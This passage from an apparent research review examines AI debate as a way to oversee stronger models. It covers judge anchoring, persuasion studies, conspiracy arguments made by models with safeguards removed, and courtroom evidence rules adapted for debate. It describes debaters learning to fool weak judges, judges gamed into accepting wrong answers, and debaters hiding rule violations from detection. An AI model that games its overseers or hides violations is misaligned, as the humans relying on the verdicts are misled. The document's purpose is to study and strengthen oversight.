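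A judge that over-corrects would penalise an honest debater for a real citation or justified confidence, and dishonest debaters would learn to write plainly. Varying which answer has such a feature, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their padding tests, would teach a judge that the feature is uninformative.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Some wrong answers are convincing without any polish. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3 4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted. Zhou checked the answers against a key that was kept out of training.

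After two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge passed had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers that fooled the judge had become shorter and were neatly set out, but contained arithmetic errors. They had little style for a judge to ignore or a neutral rewrite to remove. They also fooled judges that had not been used in training. A panel of three models from different developers unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

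Zhou then told the judge to recompute each solution independently and reject it if in doubt. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. This test used only 128 problems. In a test on 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each one without seeing the proposed answer did about as well and accepted 97% of the right answers.

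The difference between the two prompts suggests that a judge can go through the motions of checking while following the answer in front of it. Zhou calls this anchoring and gives a way to detect it. If a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptances, F, therefore satisfies

F ≤ 1 − a,

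where a is the judge's own accuracy on those problems. This judge solved 93% of them, so F should have been at most 0.07. The 0.719 under the recompute prompt is ten times that, which means the judge's calculations were not independent.

The same formula shows why the judge must be able to attempt the problem. A judge that solves only 30% of problems could accept up to 70% of wrong answers under the guarantee, and it would reject about 70% of right answers because its own answer would not match them. In a programming test, committing to its own solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but hurt one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

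This limits what the method can do for debate. Zhou deliberately handicapped the model's answers by not letting it reason first, so the judge was far better at the problems than the solver. Debate is meant for the opposite situation, where the judge is weaker than the debaters. Using the committed answer as the training reward kept false acceptances at zero, but the solver's accuracy hardly changed.

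A judge that cannot solve a problem might still commit to criteria before reading the arguments. Zhou suggests rubrics or tests that a program can run as possible extensions for open-ended work. In the lease dispute, the judge could write down in advance that it needs the full text of any clause allowing pets, including its conditions. The clipped quotation would then fail that standard.

### Checking a critic's claim or trusting it

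In a debate, both the solver and the critic can anchor the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model was both solver and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The critic could agree with the solution. On three pairs, the judge was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones with debate than with consultancy, mostly because it stopped accepting wrong ones.

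The researchers checked a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that benefited, it had done so in at least 88% of consultancies and 91% of debates. In the other two, a critic seemed to make the judge less likely to do so. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These judges summarised the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony.

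Their critics were also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so they could give it little help. With only five pairs, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a trusting judge.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update from June 2026, suggests that even the successful judges were less independent than they seemed. The stronger Qwen judge had appeared to check the solution nearly every time, but its recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But the researchers conclude that the judges were probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. As in Zhou's experiment, judges that wrote out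 calculations had not necessarily worked them out independently.

The update also suggests that showing judges less advocacy is a simple way to protect them. On mathematics problems, all three judges did worse after the solver made further speeches defending its solution than when they saw the solution alone. Their scores fell by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. There was no such pattern on programming problems.

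### Which judges need protection

A judge's existing beliefs can matter as much as what it reads. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges began with a true general belief about an unfamiliar technology, and the rest began with a false one. This makes it possible to see whether a debate corrects mistaken judges or only reinforces what they already think.

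The human judges had their own beliefs. The researchers wrote a belief into the models' instructions, and also tested the models without one.

| Judge | No belief supplied, before → after debate | Half true and half false beliefs, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
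| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed little overall because debate raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the model had the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. Hearing both sides apparently gave the model more reasons for whatever it already believed. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller open models, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate when it was given no belief.

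These figures may overstate how hard the models are to persuade. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so some may have kept it only because they were told to adopt it. The models without a supplied belief probably had many of the facts right already, so debate could add little.

Still, the results suggest that weak model judges need protection most. Debate alone did not reliably correct them, and developers would use them for the huge number of verdicts that training requires. They are also the least able to use Zhou's remedy, because they often cannot solve the problem themselves. Because models differ, developers would have to test each judge separately, including on debates where it starts with a false belief or the critic is wrong.

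Presentation can sway human judges too. An accuracy of 57.6% is far too low to rely on, even though Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to exploit anyone. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, padding and jargon did influence people's verdicts. However, when Carro and colleagues pooled several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The same method brought no significant gain for panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which tend to share the same mistakes.

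## Persuasion by quantity of information in conversations with people

Training a judge to ignore tone and formatting helps only to the extent that tone and formatting persuade. In recent experiments where AI systems tried to change people's minds, the number of factual claims a system made seemed to matter more than most rhetorical techniques.

### Champion debaters against AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the British monarchy, from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

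The researchers measured each persuader's effect in points on this scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

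All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The coaching took another eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI system, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims. But in a direct comparison they improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

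### An AI system held to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately. To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers added a restricted version of the AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and had a target average of 51 words per reply.

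The models did not keep reliably to a word count, so the researchers reset the target in the prompt every day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here ℓ is the new target, E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations finished. If E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words. The restriction therefore matched the model's average length to the debaters', but any single message could be longer.

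Under these conditions, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | About 61 | About 5 | 9.7 |
| Restricted AI | About 51 | About 12 | About 10 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 in the first experiment | About 37 | About 14 |

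A strict length limit can therefore weaken a strong persuader, but about 70% of the effect remained. Replies became about 83% shorter, while the number of claims fell by only about two thirds, so the restricted AI made roughly twice as many claims per word. A debater under a word limit might likewise cut explanation before facts.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of length and speed, because the researchers restricted both together. Length probably explains most of the drop in the number of claims, since both versions of the AI had about the same number of exchanges. But a long, instant reply might also impress people for reasons unrelated to its facts.

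Another possible explanation is that people treated the restricted AI more like a person. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to persuasion, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it. In the restriction test, people rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, so some of them may have argued back more.

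Other ratings favour the explanation based on information. The restriction lowered people's ratings of the arguments' strength and of their own learning by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only six or seven.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims also closely predicted the size of the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have had some other advantage, such as choosing better facts or using arguments that did not depend on facts.

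The fourth experiment, in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, also involved more than information. An AI system raised the average donation by 17.2 pence, compared with 6.4 pence for professional canvassers who had worked for a firm with years of experience fundraising for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to use facts about what donations achieve, but people also rated it higher than the canvassers on the six other methods of persuasion they measured, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan their donation.

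### Comparing methods of persuasion

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared methods of persuasion directly. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political positions with 76,977 people in Britain. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. One instructed the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience. Another called for plenty of facts and evidence.

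The information prompt worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers defined information density as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive (r = 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims independently of the rest of the prompt. A model told to use evidence may also sound more serious or stay closer to the subject, which could also persuade people.

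Quantity of information explains less of the gain from selecting replies for persuasiveness. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest apparently came from other features of the selected replies.

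Greater persuasion also came with some loss of accuracy. Across all models, 81% of fact-checked claims were rated more accurate than not. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Choosing the most persuasive replies made the open models about two percentage points less accurate.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

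### Telling the persuader to be accurate

Most of the political positions had no correct answer, so these experiments could not show whether facts persuade people equally well of true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

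Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100 and what share of the model's supporting claims were clearly false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
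| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The instruction weakened the arguments for the theories by about two thirds. It also slightly weakened the arguments against them, but that drop could be due to chance.

Both standard versions wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and made similar numbers of substantive claims, so the instruction did not work by making the model say less. A length limit restricts a true argument as much as a false one, so limiting which facts a persuader may use looks like a more promising way to favour the right answer than limiting how many words it may write.

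The two-thirds figure probably overstates what such a rule would achieve in a debate. The model told to be accurate did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. A debater rewarded for defending an assigned answer would have a strong reason not to change sides, so a reduction of about a third is the more relevant estimate. Even this estimate is tentative, because Costello and colleagues did not preregister the accuracy experiment and recruited its participants separately.

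A true claim can also support a false conclusion, as the clipped quotation did in the dispute about the lease. In the quarter of conversations where the arguments for a theory were most accurate, belief in it still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without the accuracy instruction, and by 5.1 points in the experiment with the instruction.

The fourth experiment tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all raised belief, by 16 to 23 points. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

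GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build a preference for the truth into a capable model, but these models had not been trained with rewards for winning. The critic in Google DeepMind's debates stopped acting as an "Honest Broker" during that kind of training. Developers who train models to debate would therefore need to enforce accuracy by checking facts, which is hardest on the questions for which they most need debate.

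### What neutral rewriting would leave

In the 2026 experiments, an unrestricted AI made about six checkable claims per reply. If a neutral rewriter cut such a reply from 294 words to 150 by removing only emphasis, compliments and repetition, all six claims would remain, about three times as many as the restricted AI made per reply. To the extent that the claims themselves persuade people, the shorter reply would keep most of its persuasive effect. This is an inference, because none of the three studies tested a rewriter. A rewrite could also make the facts less persuasive by removing the sentences that explain why they matter.

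The persuaders in these conversations had no opponent, and adding one might change the results. In a debate, both sides could supply many facts, so quantity alone would give neither an advantage. The opponent could also add missing context, if it had room to answer so many claims.

Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that replies help. After the model with its safeguards removed had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the second AI had advantages that a debater cannot count on. Participants had just read a warning that the first AI might have used false information, the second AI could see the first one's instructions, and nobody defended the original argument.

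It is also unclear how much persuasion of this kind happens outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that study results have not translated into real-world persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says the difficult part is getting people's attention. That difficulty offers little reassurance about debate, where the judge has to read the arguments. The judge also usually knows less than the debaters, and the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

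A more basic objection is that changing one's mind because of facts is often reasonable. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* calls this "a good thing" in the rest of its title, and argues that facts keep some of their value even if people select or invent them for political ends. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. On this view, a judge who is persuaded by a large number of relevant facts may be judging properly, and removing those facts would make the verdict worse.

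The conspiracy experiments partly support this view. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind by a large amount. With the safeguards removed, they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. But participants do not seem to have noticed which side had the better facts. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said they had learned more from them.

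## Courtroom limits on evidence and advocacy

A fact can persuade people for a bad reason. Jurors who learn that a defendant once assaulted someone may convict on weak evidence of a new crime. American trial law has detailed rules about such facts. A trial resembles AI debate in that two advocates argue opposite sides before people who know less about the case than the advocates do.

In a jury trial, the jury has the same role as the judge in a debate. The trial judge decides what the jury may hear.

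### What the rules restrict

The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets out the rules for evidence in federal trials. Lawyers must also follow professional rules, which most states base on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Federal appeals have their own procedural rules.

| Rule | Abuse it targets | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Rule 403 | Relevant evidence that inflames, confuses or swamps the jury | Trial judge |
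| Evidence Rule 611 | Questions that harass witnesses, waste time or suggest the answer | Trial judge |
| Evidence Rule 107 | Diagrams and animations that jurors might mistake for evidence | Trial judge |
| Evidence Rules 801 and 802, on hearsay | Second-hand statements whose makers the opponent cannot question | Trial judge |
| Model Rule 3.4(e) | Lawyers who vouch for their case or hint at things they cannot prove | Trial judge and state disciplinary bodies |
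| Appellate Rule 32 | Overlong written arguments | Appeals court and its clerk |

Rule 403 lets the trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweighs its probative value (how much it helps to prove something). In close cases, the jury therefore hears the evidence. Other rules set different thresholds. In civil cases about sexual misconduct, for example, a judge can admit evidence of the victim's sexual history only if its probative value substantially outweighs the harm. A debate designer could also vary the threshold by type of material.

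Under Rule 611, lawyers generally may not ask their own witnesses leading questions, which suggest the answer, because a friendly witness might simply agree. Lawyers may ask leading questions of the other side's witnesses, who have reason to be evasive.

Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, was the first written federal standard for diagrams, models and simulations that help a jury understand the evidence (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025, *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*). Jurors normally cannot take such an aid with them when they deliberate. A debate could treat explanations similarly, by labelling an analogy as an aid and removing it before the judge decides.

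Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what the statement says. If a witness repeats Sam's claim to have seen a red car, the opponent cannot ask Sam how dark it was. The rule against hearsay has many exceptions. For example, an expert who relies on a respected textbook may have a passage read aloud, but the jury does not get the book as an exhibit.

Model Rule 3.4(e) bars lawyers at trial from referring to anything that they do not reasonably believe is relevant or that admissible evidence will not support. The rule also bars them from giving a personal opinion on who is guilty or which witness is honest. A lawyer may still argue that the evidence shows a witness is lying, so lawyers can get around part of the ban with careful phrasing.

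Appellate Rule 32 limits a main brief to 30 pages or 13,000 words, and a reply to half that. The lawyer certifies the word count and can ask the court for a higher limit. The critics in Google DeepMind's debates were limited to 150 words and could not ask for more.

### The lease dispute in court

Suppose the polished argument about the tenant's dog came before a jury. The landlord's lawyer could challenge most of it:

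- **"Any experienced property lawyer will recognise...":** This needs support from a qualified expert, whom the landlord's lawyer could then question.
- **The clipped quotation from clause 15:** Evidence Rule 106 lets the opponent require the rest of a statement at once if fairness calls for it. The jury would immediately hear the words "In ground-floor flats".
- **The landlord's letter about the well-behaved dog:** An opposing party's own statement does not count as hearsay. But the dog's behaviour has no bearing on what clause 15 permits, so the letter is irrelevant.
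- **"No reasonable doubt":** This would probably survive as a comment on the evidence.

The landlord's lawyer normally has to object promptly and give a specific ground, so the rules depend on an alert opponent as well as a competent trial judge.

### Old Chief's offer to concede

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) shows how a court can remove prejudicial detail while keeping the fact it proves. Johnny Lynn Old Chief faced assault and gun charges after a 1993 fight that involved at least one gunshot. One charge was possessing a gun after a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. His earlier conviction was for an assault that caused serious injury.

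Old Chief offered to stipulate, or formally agree, that he had a qualifying conviction. The jury would then have learned that fact but not the name of the crime. The prosecutor refused, and the judge admitted the full record, which named the victim and described the injury as serious. The jury convicted Old Chief on all counts.

By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have excluded the record. It reasoned in three steps:

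1. The name of the old crime was relevant, because it helped to show that the law barred Old Chief from having a gun.
2. The value of evidence depends on what else could prove the same point. If trial judges assessed each item separately, a party could always try the most inflammatory proof first and fall back on something milder if that failed.
3. Old Chief's admission proved the point just as well, without encouraging jurors to think that someone who had committed one assault had probably committed another.

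Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the record had a value of 10 and a danger of 8. It would be admissible if considered alone. But if the admission already supplied all 10 points of value, the record would add only danger.

The Court limited this holding to proof of a defendant's legal status. In general, prosecutors may refuse such an offer and present their own evidence. The Court gave several reasons:

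- One piece of evidence can prove several things. An account of a shooting may show both who fired and why.
- Concrete details can make jurors more willing to reach a difficult verdict.
- Jurors expect certain kinds of proof, such as the gun in a gun case, and may hold its absence against the prosecution.
- A gap in the story may make them wonder what someone is hiding.

The Court wrote that "a syllogism is not a story." In *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda*, Lempert (2001) used the case to propose a programme of research on how juries actually think. Experiments on story order also address this question.

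The four dissenting justices replied that jurors would wonder about the unnamed crime too, and that an instruction could limit the harm. But the instruction in this case told jurors to use the conviction only to assess Old Chief's believability as a witness, and he had not testified. The majority pointed out that, taken literally, it would have required jurors to acquit him of possessing a gun as a convicted felon.

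Model judges may need similar protection from prejudicial material. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models acting as jurors formed early impressions that were hard to change. A defendant's emotional statements could help or hurt the defendant's case.

A debate could adopt the holding as a rule that once one side concedes a point, nobody may add vivid material that supports only that point. The Court's general rule is a reason not to take this too far. In the lease dispute, the tenant's debater might concede that "clause 15 has conditions" to keep the judge from reading those conditions. The concession would be true but omit the fact that decides the case.

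### An Athenian ban on irrelevant speech

Some ancient courts went further than Rule 403. In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle reports that the Areopagus, an Athenian court that tried murder cases, forbade speaking outside the subject. He approved, because stirring up anger, envy or pity in jurors is like bending a ruler before measuring with it. He added that if every court had such a rule, the rhetoric teachers of his day would have nothing to say.

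Lanni (2000), in *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria*, examines how the ban worked. The court's members were former magistrates who served for life. Speakers could not list their public services or attack an opponent's character, and according to one ancient source, emotional appeals were also forbidden. It is uncertain how the court enforced these rules, although a late source describes a herald silencing offenders.

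Six speeches survive from the Areopagus and other homicide courts with a similar rule. Only three passages in them use the speaker's good deeds or the opponent's bad character, while speeches on similar charges in the ordinary courts use both freely. One speech from the ordinary courts has six sections attacking the defendant and his family. The ban therefore seems to have had some effect, though six speeches are a small sample.

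Speakers also evaded the ban on irrelevant material. One criticised his opponent's record as a soldier, then said he could tell the court much more but the law forbade it. Appeals for pity were common despite the ban.

Athens did not extend the rule to its ordinary courts, where large juries of citizens decided cases. Lanni suggests that Athenians wanted these juries to have broad discretion and to consider the wider context of a dispute. The rule might also have been harder to enforce there, because jurors had less legal experience than the members of the Areopagus. A weak judge in an AI debate is more like a citizen jury than like the Areopagus, so it would probably need someone else to enforce such a rule.

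### Turning the rules into a debate format

| Rule for debaters | Courtroom model | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Appellate Rule 32 | The whole rule |
| Let the opponent extend any quotation | Rule 106 | That the added words are genuine and adjacent |
| Use only evidence from a shared record | Model Rule 3.4(e) | That the item is in the record, but not that it supports the claim |
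| Do not vouch for your own honesty or certainty | Model Rule 3.4(e) | Obvious phrases, but not every paraphrase |
| Rely on a person's word only if the opponent can question them | Hearsay rule | That the person is available |
| Label explanatory aids and withdraw them before the verdict | Rule 107 | That the label is there, but not that the aid is fair |
| Leave out material that misleads more than it informs | Rule 403 | Almost nothing |
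| Use the less inflammatory of two equally good proofs | *Old Chief* | Almost nothing |

A strict hearsay rule would make many debates impossible, because they rely on scientific papers whose authors are not there to answer questions. Verified quotations are a partial substitute for questioning them, although a correctly quoted author may still be wrong.

The last two rules need a gatekeeper who sees material that the judge does not. A debater would submit a passage, the opponent would object on a stated ground, and the gatekeeper would rule before the judge read anything. Courts also hold some hearings without the jury, and the side that loses a ruling can put the excluded evidence on record for an appeal. Debate developers could save excluded passages and have a more careful reviewer check a sample.

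AI debate has one clear advantage over jury trials in handling inadmissible evidence. Developers can delete the passage and restart the model judge from an earlier point, whereas jurors can only try to disregard what they have heard.

### AI systems that use courtroom rules

*LabourCrew* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about labour law by having AI advocates argue. The advocates can retrieve evidence only from a shared ledger, so a later check can trace their claims. This resembles the ban on alluding to unsupported matter, except that software enforces it. Compared with unrestricted access, the restriction greatly reduced unsupported claims but only moderately improved how faithful the claims were to the retrieved text. Without the restriction, the advocates mostly cited evidence from outside the ledger rather than inventing things.

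*CLAIR-Fin* (2026) applies something like the requirement to state a ground for each objection. In this system for answering financial questions, one model drafts a claim and an opposing model looks for six kinds of fault:

- wrong numbers
- the wrong scope
- the wrong time period
- overstated causes
- missing citations
- readings from charts that are too precise

A serious fault triggers a rebuttal, with at most two rebuttals before a final audit. Limiting critics to listed objections leaves little room for attacks on an opponent's character, although a critic could still invent a wrong number.

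The detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues show that evidence rules do not neutralise rhetoric. Both debaters had access to the same story, and their instructions barred outside evidence, invented facts and new evidence in rebuttals. Even so, the rhetorical devices shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The debates also had no gatekeeper to rule on jargon or padding.

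*Arguing for the Truth?* reports a small experiment by a lawyer, Mester, in which debates had closing statements, as trials do, and word limits, but no rules of evidence. In six debates, the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, said that one answer was correct but declared the debater for the other answer the winner. Juries avoid this confusion because they decide on the charge, not on which lawyer argued better. Asking a debate judge only which answer is correct would also avoid it.

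### When the gatekeeper is weaker than the debaters

To apply Rule 403, a gatekeeper must estimate how much a piece of evidence helps to prove the point. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, this could mean knowing whether a particular lemma is decisive or a distraction. A weak gatekeeper finds this as hard as a weak judge does, and a gatekeeper who could do it reliably might not need the debate.

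A gatekeeper's mistakes may also hurt the honest side more. Suppose the gatekeeper has an independent 10% chance of ruling wrongly on each item. An honest debater who needs three linked facts gets all three admitted 73% of the time. A dishonest debater who offers five misleading items gets at least one admitted 41% of the time. Training could lower the first figure and raise the second, as debaters learn which objections and excuses the gatekeeper accepts.

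Tests of automated gatekeepers have found both kinds of mistake. *CANONIC* (2026) reports that no gate that checked only the prose could consistently separate reliable from unreliable content. A gate that compared claims with a collection of evidence did better, but it rejected 72% of true claims when the collection contained no independent support for them. Such a gate would often exclude an honest debater's new discovery.

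In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), replacing a model judge with a fixed rule for checking evidence lowered accuracy from 78% to 39% on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted. Using the rule only to veto the judge's verdicts gave an accuracy of 65%. The vetoes caught conflicts in the evidence that the judge had missed, but they also blocked some correct verdicts.

Controlling improper questions is also difficult. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared models with human court participants. Evaluators preferred the model judge's control of improper questioning in 55% of cases, a low score for the system. They preferred the model prosecutor's questioning in only 40%. In one example, the prosecutor asked leading questions.

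One response is to use a stronger model as the gatekeeper. *GRACE* (2026), a project on legal reasoning about Canadian statutes, first used software to confirm that quotations were real. A stronger model from a different family then checked the reasoning in a sample of answers. This model had to work through the statute before reading an answer's conclusion, and name a specific defect whenever it deducted marks. But for debates between the strongest available models, there may be no stronger model to act as gatekeeper.

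Another approach is to limit what the model judge can decide. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) proposes first sorting candidate answers into groups with a simple check, such as whether the answer appears in the retrieved evidence. The judge can rank answers within a group, but it cannot move an answer that failed the check above one that passed, however persuasive the failed answer is. A quotation cut in a misleading way would still pass this check.

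Courts can also appoint an expert, whom both sides may question. A debate could similarly use a third model with no stake in the outcome, though one from the same developer might share the debaters' blind spots.

A weak gatekeeper should probably exclude less evidence than a strong one. An opponent can respond to misleading evidence that is admitted, but an honest debater cannot win with a decisive fact that the judge never sees.

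### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

The evidence rules aim for fairness and for limiting cost and delay, as well as for finding the truth. Some rules exclude informative evidence for reasons other than accuracy. For example, a party generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing this could discourage repairs. Jurors usually cannot testify about their deliberations to overturn a verdict, which protects finality at the risk of leaving mistakes in place. Developers of AI debate systems have little reason to copy such rules, because they can read a model judge's reasoning and rerun the debate as often as they like.

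Courts also seldom learn whether a verdict was correct, so a rule's long history is weak evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate. Debate researchers can test a rule directly on questions with known answers.

Lawyers who break professional rules risk a reprimand or the loss of their licence, which may matter more to them than winning one case. The nearest equivalent in debate training is a penalty for violations, but it applies only when someone detects them, so a debater may learn to hide violations instead of avoiding them. Model Rule 3.4(e) also depends partly on what the lawyer reasonably believes, which is even harder to establish for an AI model.

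## Rules of competitive debate

Competitive debaters get a verdict after every round and can try something different in the next one, whereas courts rarely learn whether a verdict was right and change their rules slowly. Tournaments also assign the sides, so debaters often have to defend positions they do not hold. Their habits therefore show how skilled people exploit a format, but much less about accuracy, because most debate topics have no agreed answer.

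### How a policy debate works

In policy debate, an American format, two teams of two argue for and against a change in policy. The National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) sets out the order:

1. The affirmative and negative teams take turns giving four constructive speeches of eight minutes each. After each speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes.
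2. The teams then give four rebuttals of five minutes each. The negative team goes first and the affirmative team goes last.

Constructive speeches introduce a team's arguments. Rebuttals may only develop those arguments or answer the other side's. The manual's rules for policy debate do not state this ban on new arguments, so enforcement depends on the judges. Cross-examination lets a debater establish what an opponent meant. Unlike the saved copies in OpenAI's version, however, a human opponent can see where the questions are leading.

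Debaters spend much of their time reading aloud passages from articles, books and reports as evidence. Teams used to bring enormous amounts of this evidence on paper. According to Northwestern University's *Pointed Words*, a coach there measured the back of a minivan and found that it would hold more paper in banana boxes than in plastic tubs.

Judges and debaters keep track of the arguments by "flowing", which means writing each one down with the replies beside it. They can then quickly see which arguments nobody answered.

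### Why debaters speak at 300 words a minute

Judges in policy debate usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded. This keeps their own opinions out of the verdict, but it also rewards a team for making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer.

The speaking order makes this worse. The negative team's last constructive speech comes just before its first rebuttal, so the affirmative team has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, and with 50 words per argument, the negative team can make 39 arguments in that time, which leaves the affirmative speaker less than eight seconds to answer each. If the negative team doubles its speed, it can make 78 arguments, and the affirmative speaker has less than four seconds for each. The affirmative speaker must then speed up too or leave arguments unanswered.

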